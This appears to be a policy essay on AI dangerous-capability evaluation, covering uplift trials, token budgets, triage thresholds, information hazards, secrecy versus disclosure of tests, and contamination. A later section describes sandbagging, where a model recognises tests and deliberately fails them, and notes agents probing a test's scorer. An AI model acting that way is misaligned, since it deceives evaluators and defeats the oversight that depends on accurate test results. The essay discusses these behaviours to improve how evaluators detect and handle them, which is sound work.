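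On benchmark scores alone, the leading models in the trial, including o3, would have been among the first chosen for deeper testing. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with language models would finish the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. Both figures, and the gap between them, were much too high.

The researchers suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, may be a poor measure of what a novice can get out of a model. A novice may not know what to ask next or may miss a wrong answer. Using the models more didn't predict success at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

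The trial could easily have missed a real effect, so this may not be a false alarm by the benchmarks. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A deep test can therefore also have a high miss rate. If each of the 13 deep tests in the two-check example had only a 36% chance of detecting a dangerous model, they would have identified two or three dangerous models instead of seven.

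How reassuring the result is depends on how large an effect would be worrying. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift trials should treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. They say researchers should decide on the smallest uplift that would matter, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and claim safety only if the results rule it out. They measure uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of a worrying level. By that standard the trial is fairly reassuring about novices, because the 95% confidence interval for completing the core tasks has an upper limit of 2.62, but it doesn't settle whether the model could double their performance.

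The study is also weak evidence about current models. The volunteers used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 became available partway through. All of these were more than a year old by October 2026. The volunteers worked in an ordinary chat window, without agents that could run biological software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

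Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to stretch such trials further. Researchers would fit a regression that predicts uplift U from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ.

Each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is that benchmark's weight, estimated from past trials. As in METR's plan for periodic trials, most new models would get only the benchmarks, but those with a high predicted uplift would also get a human trial. This is the right goal, but there isn't yet enough data to reach it. The regression needs trials on many different models, and volunteers in the largest trial could switch between products from three companies, so it yields only one uplift figure for all the products combined. If benchmark scores rise and fall together, their separate weights would also be hard to estimate.

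### When the test budget is too small

A screen can also miss a dangerous model because the evaluators stopped the test too soon. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of the longest cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

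Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest ones first, and these are often the most worrying. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. None of the models AISI tested could finish its simulated network attack, about 20 hours' work for an expert, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A screen with a limit of 10 million would have recorded the same failure for every model, so the evaluators could not have ranked them on that task.

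Small token budgets also distort comparisons between models, because newer models usually make better use of extra tokens. AISI found that cyber capability among models from the past year rose about 60% faster when it tested them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. The dangerous models that a small-budget test misses are therefore likely to be the newest ones, which have also had the least testing of other kinds.

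Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual budgets for five public benchmarks with much larger ones. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects. They rose by only 0.3 points on a software engineering benchmark whose usual budget was already large, and by about the same on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, a small budget may only slightly lower scores on a biology question set, but may greatly lower the scores of an agent that can run biological software. Neither study tested biology directly.

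Evaluators can find out whether they stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues look at how fast the score is still rising at the limit:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2.

The result, g, is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in budget would add at the current pace, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, g is about 10 and the score is only a lower bound. All ten models tested on the set of short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. METR similarly wrote in a July 2026 note that a raw score is fine if extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account.

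This check needs no extra runs, since evaluators can read the half-budget score from the same attempts. Nobody can yet reliably predict the high-budget score from low-budget runs. AISI lists this as an open question and is working on methods for it.

### Saving attempts for the hard cases

If long attempts are necessary, evaluators have to save money elsewhere, for example by not repeating tests whose result is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduced optstop, a free tool for this. An ordinary evaluation runs every task a fixed number of times. With optstop, evaluators choose a precision in advance, and the program keeps updating a range that has, by default, a 97% probability of containing the model's true success rate. It stops testing once the range is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In the main tests, the range had to be less than 5 percentage points wide.

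*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tried this in nine settings on public benchmarks, each with about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. The program would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. The shortened tests' scores were within 0.6 percentage points of the full tests' scores on average, and the largest difference was 2.2 points. Savings were smallest, on average, for pass-or-fail tasks, which include most hacking tests, because each attempt gives little information.

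In tests for dangerous capabilities, stopping is riskiest after a long run of failures. A model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts has a 13% chance of failing 200 times in a row, and a test stopped after those failures could lead to the wrong conclusion that the model can't do the task. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the range around it as five times wider than it is, which forces more attempts. None of the nine main settings had a success rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately. He also cautions that the ranges can be too narrow when the success rate is close to zero, and that the savings come from a single experimental design.

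Evaluators would do better to raise a token limit that is too low before using optstop to cut the number of repeats. If every attempt ends at 2.5 million tokens, optstop will quickly produce a precise estimate, but only of what the model can do within that limit.

Other shortcuts have a similar limitation. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes research on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, in which cutting the computing power by a factor of 100 to 200 left the ranking of models almost unchanged. The researchers suggested running a coarse version on every model and saving the full version for the top candidates. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, make the related point that ranking models and choosing one of them need different amounts of data. This work is good evidence that a short version of a benchmark can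 replace the long one, but it doesn't show whether either version predicts the results of a laboratory trial. Most of the evidence on that still comes from the 153 novices.

### Where to set the threshold

When a miss would do far more harm than a wasted test, the threshold for deep testing should be low. A deep test is worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is greater than the cost of the test divided by the loss from a miss. If the loss is 100 times the cost, evaluators should test any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. In the invented pool, those are the 114 flagged models, including the ones that passed the second check. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, the threshold falls to 0.1% and evaluators should test every model in the pool, since even the unflagged ones have a 0.45% chance of being dangerous.

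This reasoning works well for a developer with a single new model. A low threshold adds some weeks of testing, and METR's template rightly sets the threshold far below human experts' scores.

An institute with hundreds of candidates and 13 deep tests can't follow the same rule, because loosening the first screen would lead it to find fewer dangerous models. Suppose the looser screen catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. It would miss one dangerous model instead of four, but it would flag 313 models in total. If the institute tested 13 of those at random, it would find 0.8 dangerous models on average, instead of 1.8 with the stricter screen.

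It can avoid this by using the low threshold only to decide which models stay on the list, and a separate ranking to decide which to test first. The ranking should combine signs that overlap as little as possible, such as a cyber score and ease of access, rather than three benchmarks that all depend on general ability. Models whose scores are still climbing at the token limit should move up the ranking. One or two of the 13 tests could go to randomly chosen unflagged models to learn about the screen's mistakes, though this wouldn't prove that it makes few.

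That leaves about 300 flagged models that nobody has tested. The institute shouldn't describe them as cleared. A developer that still controls access to its model can keep stricter safeguards until someone has tested it, as OpenAI did with Astra. Most of the untested models would be harmless, so their users would face unnecessary restrictions. This option isn't available for a biological tool whose weights are already public.

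## Does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

Evaluators who have flagged a model or finished testing it must decide what to publish. They could publish at least six things, some of which would help an attacker much more than others. The defenders include developers, governments and DNA-synthesis screeners, who check orders at companies that make DNA.

| What evaluators might publish | What a malicious reader gains | What a defender gains |
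|---|---|---|
| General selection criteria | Almost nothing | Developers can tell whether to expect a deep test, and outsiders can criticise the criteria |
| Exact scores and cut-offs | Little help with an attack, but a hint about which models nobody has tested in depth | Outsiders can check that evaluators applied the rule evenly |
| Names of flagged models | A shortlist of models worth trying | Developers, funders and hosting websites know where to act |
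| Threat model | A list of the obstacles to an attack, perhaps with the weakest ones marked | Governments and DNA-synthesis screeners know which obstacles to strengthen |
| Test questions | An idea of what experts think an attacker must know; with answers, some of the knowledge itself | Other evaluators can repeat the test and find faulty questions |
| Results | Evidence of which model helps with which task | Developers learn which safeguards they need, and governments learn how urgent the problem is |

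The risk also depends on how much detail is published. A report that a model doubled novices' success rate gives an attacker a reason to choose that model, while a full transcript of a successful session might give the attacker the same help the novices got.

### How an accurate warning can help an attacker

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several kinds of hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details that someone could follow, such as the blueprint for a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, if a capable person could work out the details from it. He also lists attention hazards, which can arise from drawing attention to dangerous ideas or details even when they are already public.

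A worked answer to a hazardous test question is a data hazard, and a threat model is mostly an idea hazard. Naming a published biological tool creates an attention hazard, because it draws attention to a tool that anyone could already have found.

Bostrom explains attention hazards as a search problem. There are countless ways to do harm, and adversaries have to find the ones that would work best. Defenders who announce their greatest worries do part of that search for them, and the more accurately they rank the dangers, the more work they save adversaries. So if evaluators improve a triage screen so that more of the tools it flags are dangerous, a leaked list of those tools also becomes more useful to an attacker.

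Concealing information can also backfire, because adversaries may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. An evaluator who announces that 13 tools are high-risk but refuses to name them has a milder version of this problem, because readers learn that a list of high-risk tools exists.

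Bostrom's account helps evaluators notice a risk, but it isn't enough to decide whether to publish, because he doesn't estimate how common or serious information hazards are or weigh them against the benefits of information.

### Three rules for disclosure

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, offer more practical guidance:

- Anticipate, before the work starts, whether it could produce hazardous information.
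- Consider how much the information would help good and bad actors.
- Disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones.

The first rule matters because secrecy is hard to impose late. In September 2011 a virologist told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a bird flu virus contagious in a mammal. A US advisory board considered the work only after he had submitted it to a journal, and recommended against publication. A moratorium on such research and several high-level international meetings followed. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public row about whether to release information also draws attention to it and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear. Evaluators can avoid some of this by agreeing, before they run a test, who will see the results.

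To apply the second rule, evaluators should compare the information with what is already widely available. Many attacks would require several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to reveal. Reporting that a model supplies the step where most people fail is therefore riskier than reporting that it supplies a step found in textbooks.

The comparison also depends on who the attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers would probably discover an easy insight themselves, so publishing it does little harm. If the likely attackers are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy insight can be dangerous, because many of them would never have found it. When evaluators are unsure how hazardous something is, Lewis and colleagues recommend caution, since underestimating a hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it.

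But withholding information can make it harder to find out how large a danger is. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed, but this severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the bacterium, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. Similarly, if assessors rated a tool Red by mistake and did not publish the rating, the specialists most likely to notice the error might never hear about the rating.

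The rules don't settle every case. In 2001 Australian researchers published the unexpected finding that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears about the related smallpox virus. Some people thought the information only endangered society, but some experts thought the paper helped society by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough, and it prompted efforts to develop drugs. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the case for disclosure may have to be stronger when the worst outcome threatens civilisation, but they don't say whether the mousepox paper met that standard.

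### Why software flaws are a poor guide

Computer-security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers borrowed this habit without checking that it suited their field. Their main example is GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy to show that holding it back was futile. One of them objected that OpenAI's delay had lasted several months, while security researchers often wait only about a month.

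Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can fix it completely within weeks, and many computers install the fix automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw without help. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

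AI misuse is often harder to defend against than a software flaw, which can be fixed with an update. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. No software update can change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They count only effects on security, so research that does harm security on balance could still be worth publishing for its scientific value.

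That argument is about models, code and research papers. An evaluation is closer to a report of a flaw, and whether anyone can fix the flaw depends on how the developer released the model. The developer of a hosted model can block the dangerous requests before the testers publish, but the developer of a downloadable model can't fix the copies that people already have.

### Should evaluators name a tool that nobody can recall?

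Suppose a document review has rated an openly downloadable biological tool as high-risk. Zakaria notes that most of the Global Risk Index's Red tools are openly downloadable. The Index doesn't name them.

Publishing a name would help some attackers more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most useful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. Invented figures for three kinds of reader illustrate this.

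| Reader | Could use the tool if told its name | Would have found and used it anyway | Added by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| Biologist who has never used such tools | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Specialist in such tools | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may both choose and operate tools for people, which could raise the figures in both middle columns. Publishing a tool's name becomes more dangerous if agents mostly help novices operate tools, but withholding it achieves less if agents become good at finding the right tool unaided. For now, knowing the name probably still saves effort, because the agents that Lee and colleagues tested did less well when they had to choose tools for realistic tasks.

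Defenders can do less with the name of an open tool than with news of a software flaw, but they still have some options. The developer could hold back a more capable successor. A website that hosts the weights could remove them or check who is downloading them, which would slow new users. Companies that make DNA could test whether their screening still works on sequences the tool designs. A government could pay for a deep test. The evaluator can identify most of these organizations and tell them privately.

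Critics of secrecy doubt that evaluators know everyone who could help. *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, includes 11 biosecurity experts, several of whom think their field is too secretive. One argues that secrecy makes people misjudge risks and shuts out other disciplines whose knowledge might solve the problem. Another, who knows some of the secrets, distrusts the people who guard them because the reasoning this expert could check contained too many errors. The expert suspects that these people's threat models contain severe mistakes that outsiders can't identify or correct.

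A third expert doubts that publicity gives attackers much. Anyone able to exploit advanced biotechnology can probably read the scientific literature already, and others will struggle to use a new idea. But fixing a vulnerability often takes political action and money, which governments are unlikely to provide for a problem they have never heard of.

Secrecy can also weaken a defence. One expert said in the interviews that the government gives DNA-synthesis screeners only some of the sequences it believes may be dangerous, so a screener could approve a harmful order without recognising it. This is a strong argument for telling screeners more, but a government could do that without telling the public.

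Crawford, Adamson and Ladish add that people may continue dangerous work because they have not heard about the danger. A laboratory might build a successor to a Red tool without knowing that anyone was worried about the original. Secrecy also makes policy research harder, which is why Manlangit and colleagues had to check national rules against a substitute list of tools.

Those who favour secrecy can argue that an attacker might learn a lot from very little. One expert recalls that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. This expert withholds some broad categories of threat as well as specific examples, and speaks publicly only when there is no other way to reach the people who need to know. Another expert is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write their own explaining exactly how to misuse it.

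The case against publicly naming a tool is stronger when nobody can withdraw it from circulation. If the developer still controlled the tool, the evaluator could name it safely once the safeguards were in place. Publication can't be undone, so withholding the name at first keeps both options open. Private warnings can also give defenders much of what they would gain from publication.

This conclusion holds only if the evaluator warns the people who can act. If nobody outside the assessment team sees the list, defenders don't benefit from it and nobody can correct its mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers are one attempt at a compromise between publishing everything and sharing nothing.

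Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that evaluators deciding whether to publish ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. They reject the argument that an evaluator may as well publish because somebody else will soon name the tool anyway, since every evaluator could make the same argument.

Evaluators should also be honest about why they withhold a name. In a reply to Crawford and colleagues, Gregory Lewis, lead author of the three rules, observed that experts are often discreet for reasons other than information hazards, such as political sensitivity. If a university is angry about a Red rating based only on a reading of its papers, that is a good reason to ask for its response, but it doesn't make the rating dangerous to publish.

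### When a test becomes a goal

A published test can also do harm when all its readers mean well, because developers improve what they can measure. A public set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments gives them a convenient way to track progress on a skill that medical customers would pay for. The test could then speed up the capability it was meant to warn about. (A developer could also train on the questions and raise its score without improving the skill, which makes the test less reliable.)

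In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, written at the request of ARC Evals (later METR), Christiano (2023) accepts that sharing such information can speed up AI progress. People who have underestimated AI may invest more when they see the results, and better evaluations may show researchers what to fix. He still favours publishing the tasks, the results and descriptions of what models do well or badly. His "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

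He expects publishing results to help mainly because fewer people will be surprised by what models can do. Developers who underestimate their own models take too few precautions, and governments respond largely to the capabilities they know about. The people pushing AI forward already have a good sense of these capabilities, so published results mostly inform everyone else.

Christiano also thinks that faster progress now is less harmful than it seems, at least for AI agents. He guesses that speeding up progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements. He also guesses that a day in that later period, when AI is more powerful and people are working harder on its risks, is worth about two days now. On these figures, the half-day gained later makes up for the day lost now.

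These personal guesses mainly concern the risk that AI systems escape human control. They don't account for the harm that could result from a terrorist reading the test. They also apply better to general language models than to biological tools. Thousands of people already work on improving language models, so one more benchmark changes little. In a small field like biological tools, a new benchmark could be the first easy way to compare tools on a dangerous capability, and might attract developers who had never tried to improve that capability.

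Evaluators could keep much of the benefit by publishing scores and withholding the questions, although a developer that can submit every new version for scoring could still use the scores as a target. When ARC Evals described some of its work on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it cautiously left out the transcripts and the details of the agents. Christiano wanted it to eventually share considerably more.

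### Has a published evaluation ever helped an attacker?

None of the works discussed here describes an attacker who used a published AI evaluation. This is only weak evidence that publishing is safe, because Bostrom, Lewis and colleagues, and Shevlane and Dafoe all wrote before dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models became common, and none of them set out to find such a case. An attacker who reads a public report also leaves little trace.

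The closest historical evidence concerns public statements by governments. Lewis and colleagues report that when countries renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that the Western powers considered them useful. Japan then developed its own and used them in the Second World War. Much later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme.

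Both examples involve attention rather than technical detail, so they support caution about naming tools and about announcing which threats seem most promising. They are weaker evidence of how large an evaluation's effect would be, because an evaluation report has a much smaller audience than a major treaty, which reaches every government and military.

The tone of a publication may also matter. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours thinks exciting stories about weapons built in a garage inspire attackers more than an accurate account of the cost, the years of work and the likelihood of getting caught. If so, publishing a result such as the Active Site trial's finding that few novices finished the core tasks might discourage some would-be attackers.

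Evaluators could test how much a report's details help attackers. They could give some volunteers a full evaluation report and others a version without names or threat models, then ask both groups to choose a tool for a harmless design task. If the two groups did equally well, withholding those details would probably do little to slow down an attacker of similar skill. If the group with the full report did much better, that would show the details were worth protecting.

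## Does secrecy make test results more reliable or less?

Publishing a test can make its results less reliable, because the questions may end up in the text developers use to train their next model. This matters even if no attacker ever sees the test, because evaluators want to know what the model can do outside it. Secrecy can also make results less reliable, because outsiders can't correct mistakes in questions they have never seen.

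### How a known test loses its value

Contamination happens when a test's questions or answers enter a model's training data. Developers collect much of that data from the web, where people copy, discuss and solve public benchmark questions. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, and its developer may not know this has happened.

Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of questions it has never seen, and has memorised a share *m* of the test. If it always gets the memorised questions right, and they are no harder or easier than the rest, its expected score is

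S = m + (1 − m)a.

A model that can solve half of a test's questions and has memorised 30% of them will score about 65%. In a test of dangerous skills, those extra 15 points can cause a false alarm. Evaluators can also overlook a real danger if they get used to blaming high scores on contamination. OpenAI had to build new tasks to check whether contamination explained Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

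In a test of safeguards, contamination makes a model look safer than it is. A model trained on a public list of harmful requests may refuse every request on the list but still answer a newly written one.

CAISI's figures for V4 Pro are lower than DeepSeek's own. Contamination may also explain part of this gap, but so may DeepSeek's choice of which results to report.

Unlike contamination, which can be accidental, tuning a model to stay under a known cut-off is deliberate. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that a developer could easily do this with biological models, because regulators often define them by the percentage of biological data in the training set. Suppose a regulator sets a lower compute threshold for models whose training data is more than half biological. A developer has 60 billion tokens of biological sequences and 50 billion of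 ordinary text, so the biological share is 55%. If it adds 15 billion tokens of ordinary text, the share falls to 48% and the lower threshold no longer applies, even though the model trains on the same biological sequences.

With enough models, a regulator could detect developers tuning their models to score just under a cut-off. If 12 models landed just under it and two just above, the regulator would have reason to suspect tuning. But only a handful of frontier models come out each year, so the pattern would rarely show up among them. A more practical check is a second test of the same skill that the developer doesn't know about, since a model that really lacks the skill should do badly on both.

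A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer may have trained it to, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and hold back. If it would normally succeed at a share *a* of the tasks, but recognises a share *r* of them as tests and fails those deliberately, its expected score is

S = a(1 − r).

A model that could complete half the tasks, but deliberately fails the 60% it recognises as tests, would score 20%. A model that recognises every test and still tries its hardest gets an accurate score, so evaluators need to measure both recognition and its effect on behaviour. To measure recognition, they can show the model a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and ask it which are tests. To measure the effect, they can compare its behaviour on two versions of the same task, one with signs that it is a test and one without.

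Keeping a test secret does much more to prevent contamination than to stop a model from recognizing the test. An unpublished question can still look like an exam question, with four lettered options or an invented company with no customers. Evaluators who hide the answers may also have to protect the scoring program from the model. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

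For triage, tuning and sandbagging are worse than contamination because they lower a dangerous model's score, making testers more likely to miss it. Private questions help against tuning if the developer can't guess what they cover.

### Should developers know which topics the test covers?

Teachers have long argued about whether students should know exactly what an exam will cover. Students who know may study nothing else, while some who don't may decide the syllabus is hopeless and give up. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares this choice to deterring speeding drivers, and finds that the best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. Incentives need to be concentrated on people who find the right action difficult, which for students who find learning hard means announcing exactly what the test requires.

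Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and the fine for speeding is $200. If drivers don't know which miles the police are watching, the expected fine for speeding on any one mile is $20.

| Driver's gain from speeding on each mile | Police keep the 10 miles secret | Police announce the 10 miles |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Obeys on all 100 miles | Obeys on 10 miles |
| $50 | Obeys on no miles | Obeys on 10 miles |

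Secrecy works very well on the first driver but not at all on the second, who would rather risk the fine. An announcement makes both drive safely for 10 miles.

The miles in this example could instead be 100 dangerous skills, of which an institute has time to test ten. Removing a skill from a model takes the developer some effort and may reduce sales. If failing the test would hurt the developer much more than that, the institute should keep its ten topics secret, and the developer will remove all 100 skills. If failing would hurt the developer little, a secret list achieves nothing, while an announced list at least gets the developer to remove the ten skills on it. The United States is closer to the second case, since order 14409 is voluntary and nobody has to act on CAISI's findings.

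Announced tests differ from announced speed patrols in two ways. A driver who slows down on a patrolled mile is driving more safely there, but a developer may only teach its model to do badly on the ten announced tests, without making it safer. Safe driving on ten miles also prevents some accidents, whereas an attacker who finds ten skills missing can try an eleventh. Announcing topics is therefore a poor substitute for making failure expensive.

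### Should a regulator reveal how it will mark the test?

For years, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept secret how it scored its stress tests of large American banks. The tests estimate how a bank's capital would hold up in a severe recession, and the results help determine how much capital the bank needs. In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned that full disclosure would let banks take risks in areas the test doesn't capture well. Banks complained that even with their best preparations, they could unexpectedly fail the test, with costly results.

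Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, built a mathematical model of this dispute, in which a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one:

1. The regulator announces a pass mark and how much it will reveal about its own estimates.
2. The bank learns exactly what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator gets only a rough estimate.
3. The regulator reveals its estimate or keeps it secret.
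4. The bank chooses an asset. The safe one always passes, and the risky one passes if the regulator's estimate is above the pass mark.
5. A bank that fails must switch to the safe asset, and it pays a further cost, such as a fall in its share price.

The bank always prefers the risky asset, because it doesn't bear the full damage of a crisis. Society prefers it only if it would hold enough of its value. In one of their examples, the risky asset pays $2 in normal times and ω in a crisis, the safe asset always pays $1, and a crisis has probability p. If the bank is caught short in a crisis, society loses a further L. Compared with the safe asset, the gains from the risky one are

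bank's gain = 2(1 − p) + pω − 1

society's gain = bank's gain − pL.

Suppose that p is 20% and L is $3.50. (These and the following figures are made up.) A good asset, worth 80 cents in a crisis, gains the bank 76 cents and society 6 cents. A bad asset, worth 20 cents, gains the bank 64 cents but costs society 6 cents. The bank is equally likely to be offered either. The regulator's estimate is above the pass mark for 70% of good assets and 30% of bad ones.

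If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank games the test by buying any asset that will pass, including some it knows to be bad. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to weigh its possible gain against the risk of failing. When failure costs $1, a bad asset offers a 30% chance of gaining 64 cents and a 70% chance of losing $1, so the bank avoids it but still buys the good one. When failure costs $2, the risk deters the bank from buying even the good asset.

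The regulator can reassure the nervous bank by making the test easier. Suppose a lower pass mark lets through 90% of good assets and 60% of bad ones.

| Regulator's policy | Society's average gain if failing costs the bank $1 | If failing costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the estimate | 1.2 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Keep it secret, same pass mark | 2.1 cents | 0 |
| Keep it secret, easier pass mark | 2.7 cents | 2.7 cents |

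Even with an easier test, secrecy still keeps the bank away from the bad asset. Leitner and Williams prove more generally that a regulator that can freely choose the pass mark always does better with complete secrecy than with complete disclosure.

The result reverses if banks differ widely and the regulator must use one pass mark for all of them. In the example, a reckless bank that loses only 50 cents by failing avoids the bad asset under the original test but buys it under the easier one. No pass mark suits both this bank and the nervous one. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary by the same two economists, concludes that disclosure is better in such cases.

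The regulator can also take a middle course and reveal only whether its estimate is above or below some cutoff. This policy also has a drawback, because a bank that hears "below" will usually stay away from the asset, but one that hears "above" may take too much risk. In the published version, Leitner and Williams (2023) say some disclosure may be best when banks have a large appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls are not very costly.

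### Which of these assumptions hold for AI developers?

AI developers have the same conflict of interest. A developer earns money from releasing a model but bears only part of the harm if someone misuses it, so it will sometimes want to release a model that society would rather it held back.

Developers may not know their models' dangers better than anyone else does. OpenAI, for example, underestimated the model it left unmonitored in 2026. Secrecy helps in the banking model because fear of failure makes the bank act on what it privately knows. But a secret test won't make a developer more careful about a danger it doesn't know its model has.

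Leitner and Williams also assume that the regulator can fail a bank and force it to change course. AISI and CAISI have no such power. If an institute flags a model, "failing" may mean only a few weeks of deep testing, which does the developer little harm unless it is racing a competitor. When failing does little harm to the party being tested, their results point towards a hard test combined with partial disclosure. For instance, an institute could tell a developer whether its model scored above or below the threshold for concern on the quick tests, but not the score itself. But the regulator must also keep to its announced policy, and Leitner and Williams accept that a regulator unable to do so may have to choose between full disclosure and full secrecy. The framework for order 14409 is still unpublished, so developers have little to hold the agencies to.

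AI developers also differ from one another more than banks do. A single cut-off for a university group that builds a protein tool and a company with a billion-dollar language model would be too frightening for the first or too weak for the second. This favours disclosure, but less so if evaluators set separate rules for different kinds of model, as they already do for general-purpose models and biological tools.

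The most important difference from the banking model is that an AI developer can change what the test measures. A developer that has the test questions can train on them, and the questions then no longer measure the same thing. A bank that knows how the regulator values an asset can buy more of it, but can't alter the regulator's estimate. Disclosure therefore damages an AI test more than the banking model allows for, at least when it includes the questions.

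That doesn't justify hiding the cut-off. In this theory, the banks always know the pass mark, and secrecy hides only the regulator's estimate. The nearest equivalent for AI is an institute that announces which score leads to deep testing but keeps the questions secret.

### The Federal Reserve opens its test

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's board proposed to publish the models and scenarios it uses in bank stress tests. Two governors issued statements under the same title, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. Waller (2025) supported the plan because he expected it to make the Fed more accountable, build confidence that the process was fair, and bring in feedback that would improve the models. Barr (2025) argued that disclosure would make the test "weaker and less credible". He expected banks to game it, and feared that a test that had become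 rigid would offer only false comfort.

The board sided with Waller. In February 2026 it kept the existing capital requirements in place until 2027 so that it could first use public comments to correct deficiencies in its models (Federal Reserve, 2026). On 30 September it approved the final rules by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will ask for comments on its models and scenarios every year. It will also average each bank's results over two years, partly to make capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026).

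Leitner and Williams's work doesn't show that the board chose wrongly. In their theory, large differences between banks make disclosure attractive, and the 32 banks in the 2026 test include American Express and Goldman Sachs, which are in quite different businesses. It is too early to know whether banks will game the new test.

Barr had raised a subtler objection in an April 2025 statement (Federal Reserve, 2025). Banks have a reason to complain about the parts of a model that raise their capital requirements and to keep quiet about the parts that underestimate risk. If the Fed fixes what they complain about, it will correct the errors that make the test too hard but leave those that make it too easy. The test will then gradually get easier, an effect Barr called a one-way ratchet.

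AI evaluators who invite comments should expect the same thing. A developer will report a question that exaggerates its model's skill in virology, but it has less incentive to mention one that its model fails only because the wording is bad. Public comment is therefore likely to remove more false alarms than misses, even though misses are the more serious error in triage.

Secrecy can make companies too cautious. Leitner and Williams cite evidence that uncertainty about mortgage rules led banks to lend less. A medical AI company that doesn't know what a biology test covers might similarly remove from its model harmless knowledge that doctors need.

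### Hidden tests hide their own mistakes

A private test with a faulty answer key can mislead evaluators for years. Suppose the key to a 100-question multiple-choice test is wrong on ten questions. A model that answers every question correctly will score 90%. If the institute starts deep testing at 92%, knowing the subject perfectly won't be enough to trigger it.

The errors in the answer key also lower the strongest models' scores the most. A model that guesses at random will score about 25% whether the key is right or wrong. A model that knows half the answers and guesses among the wrong options on the rest loses about three points, while a perfect model loses ten. A faulty key therefore pushes the scores of the strongest models closer together, and evaluators most need to tell those models apart.

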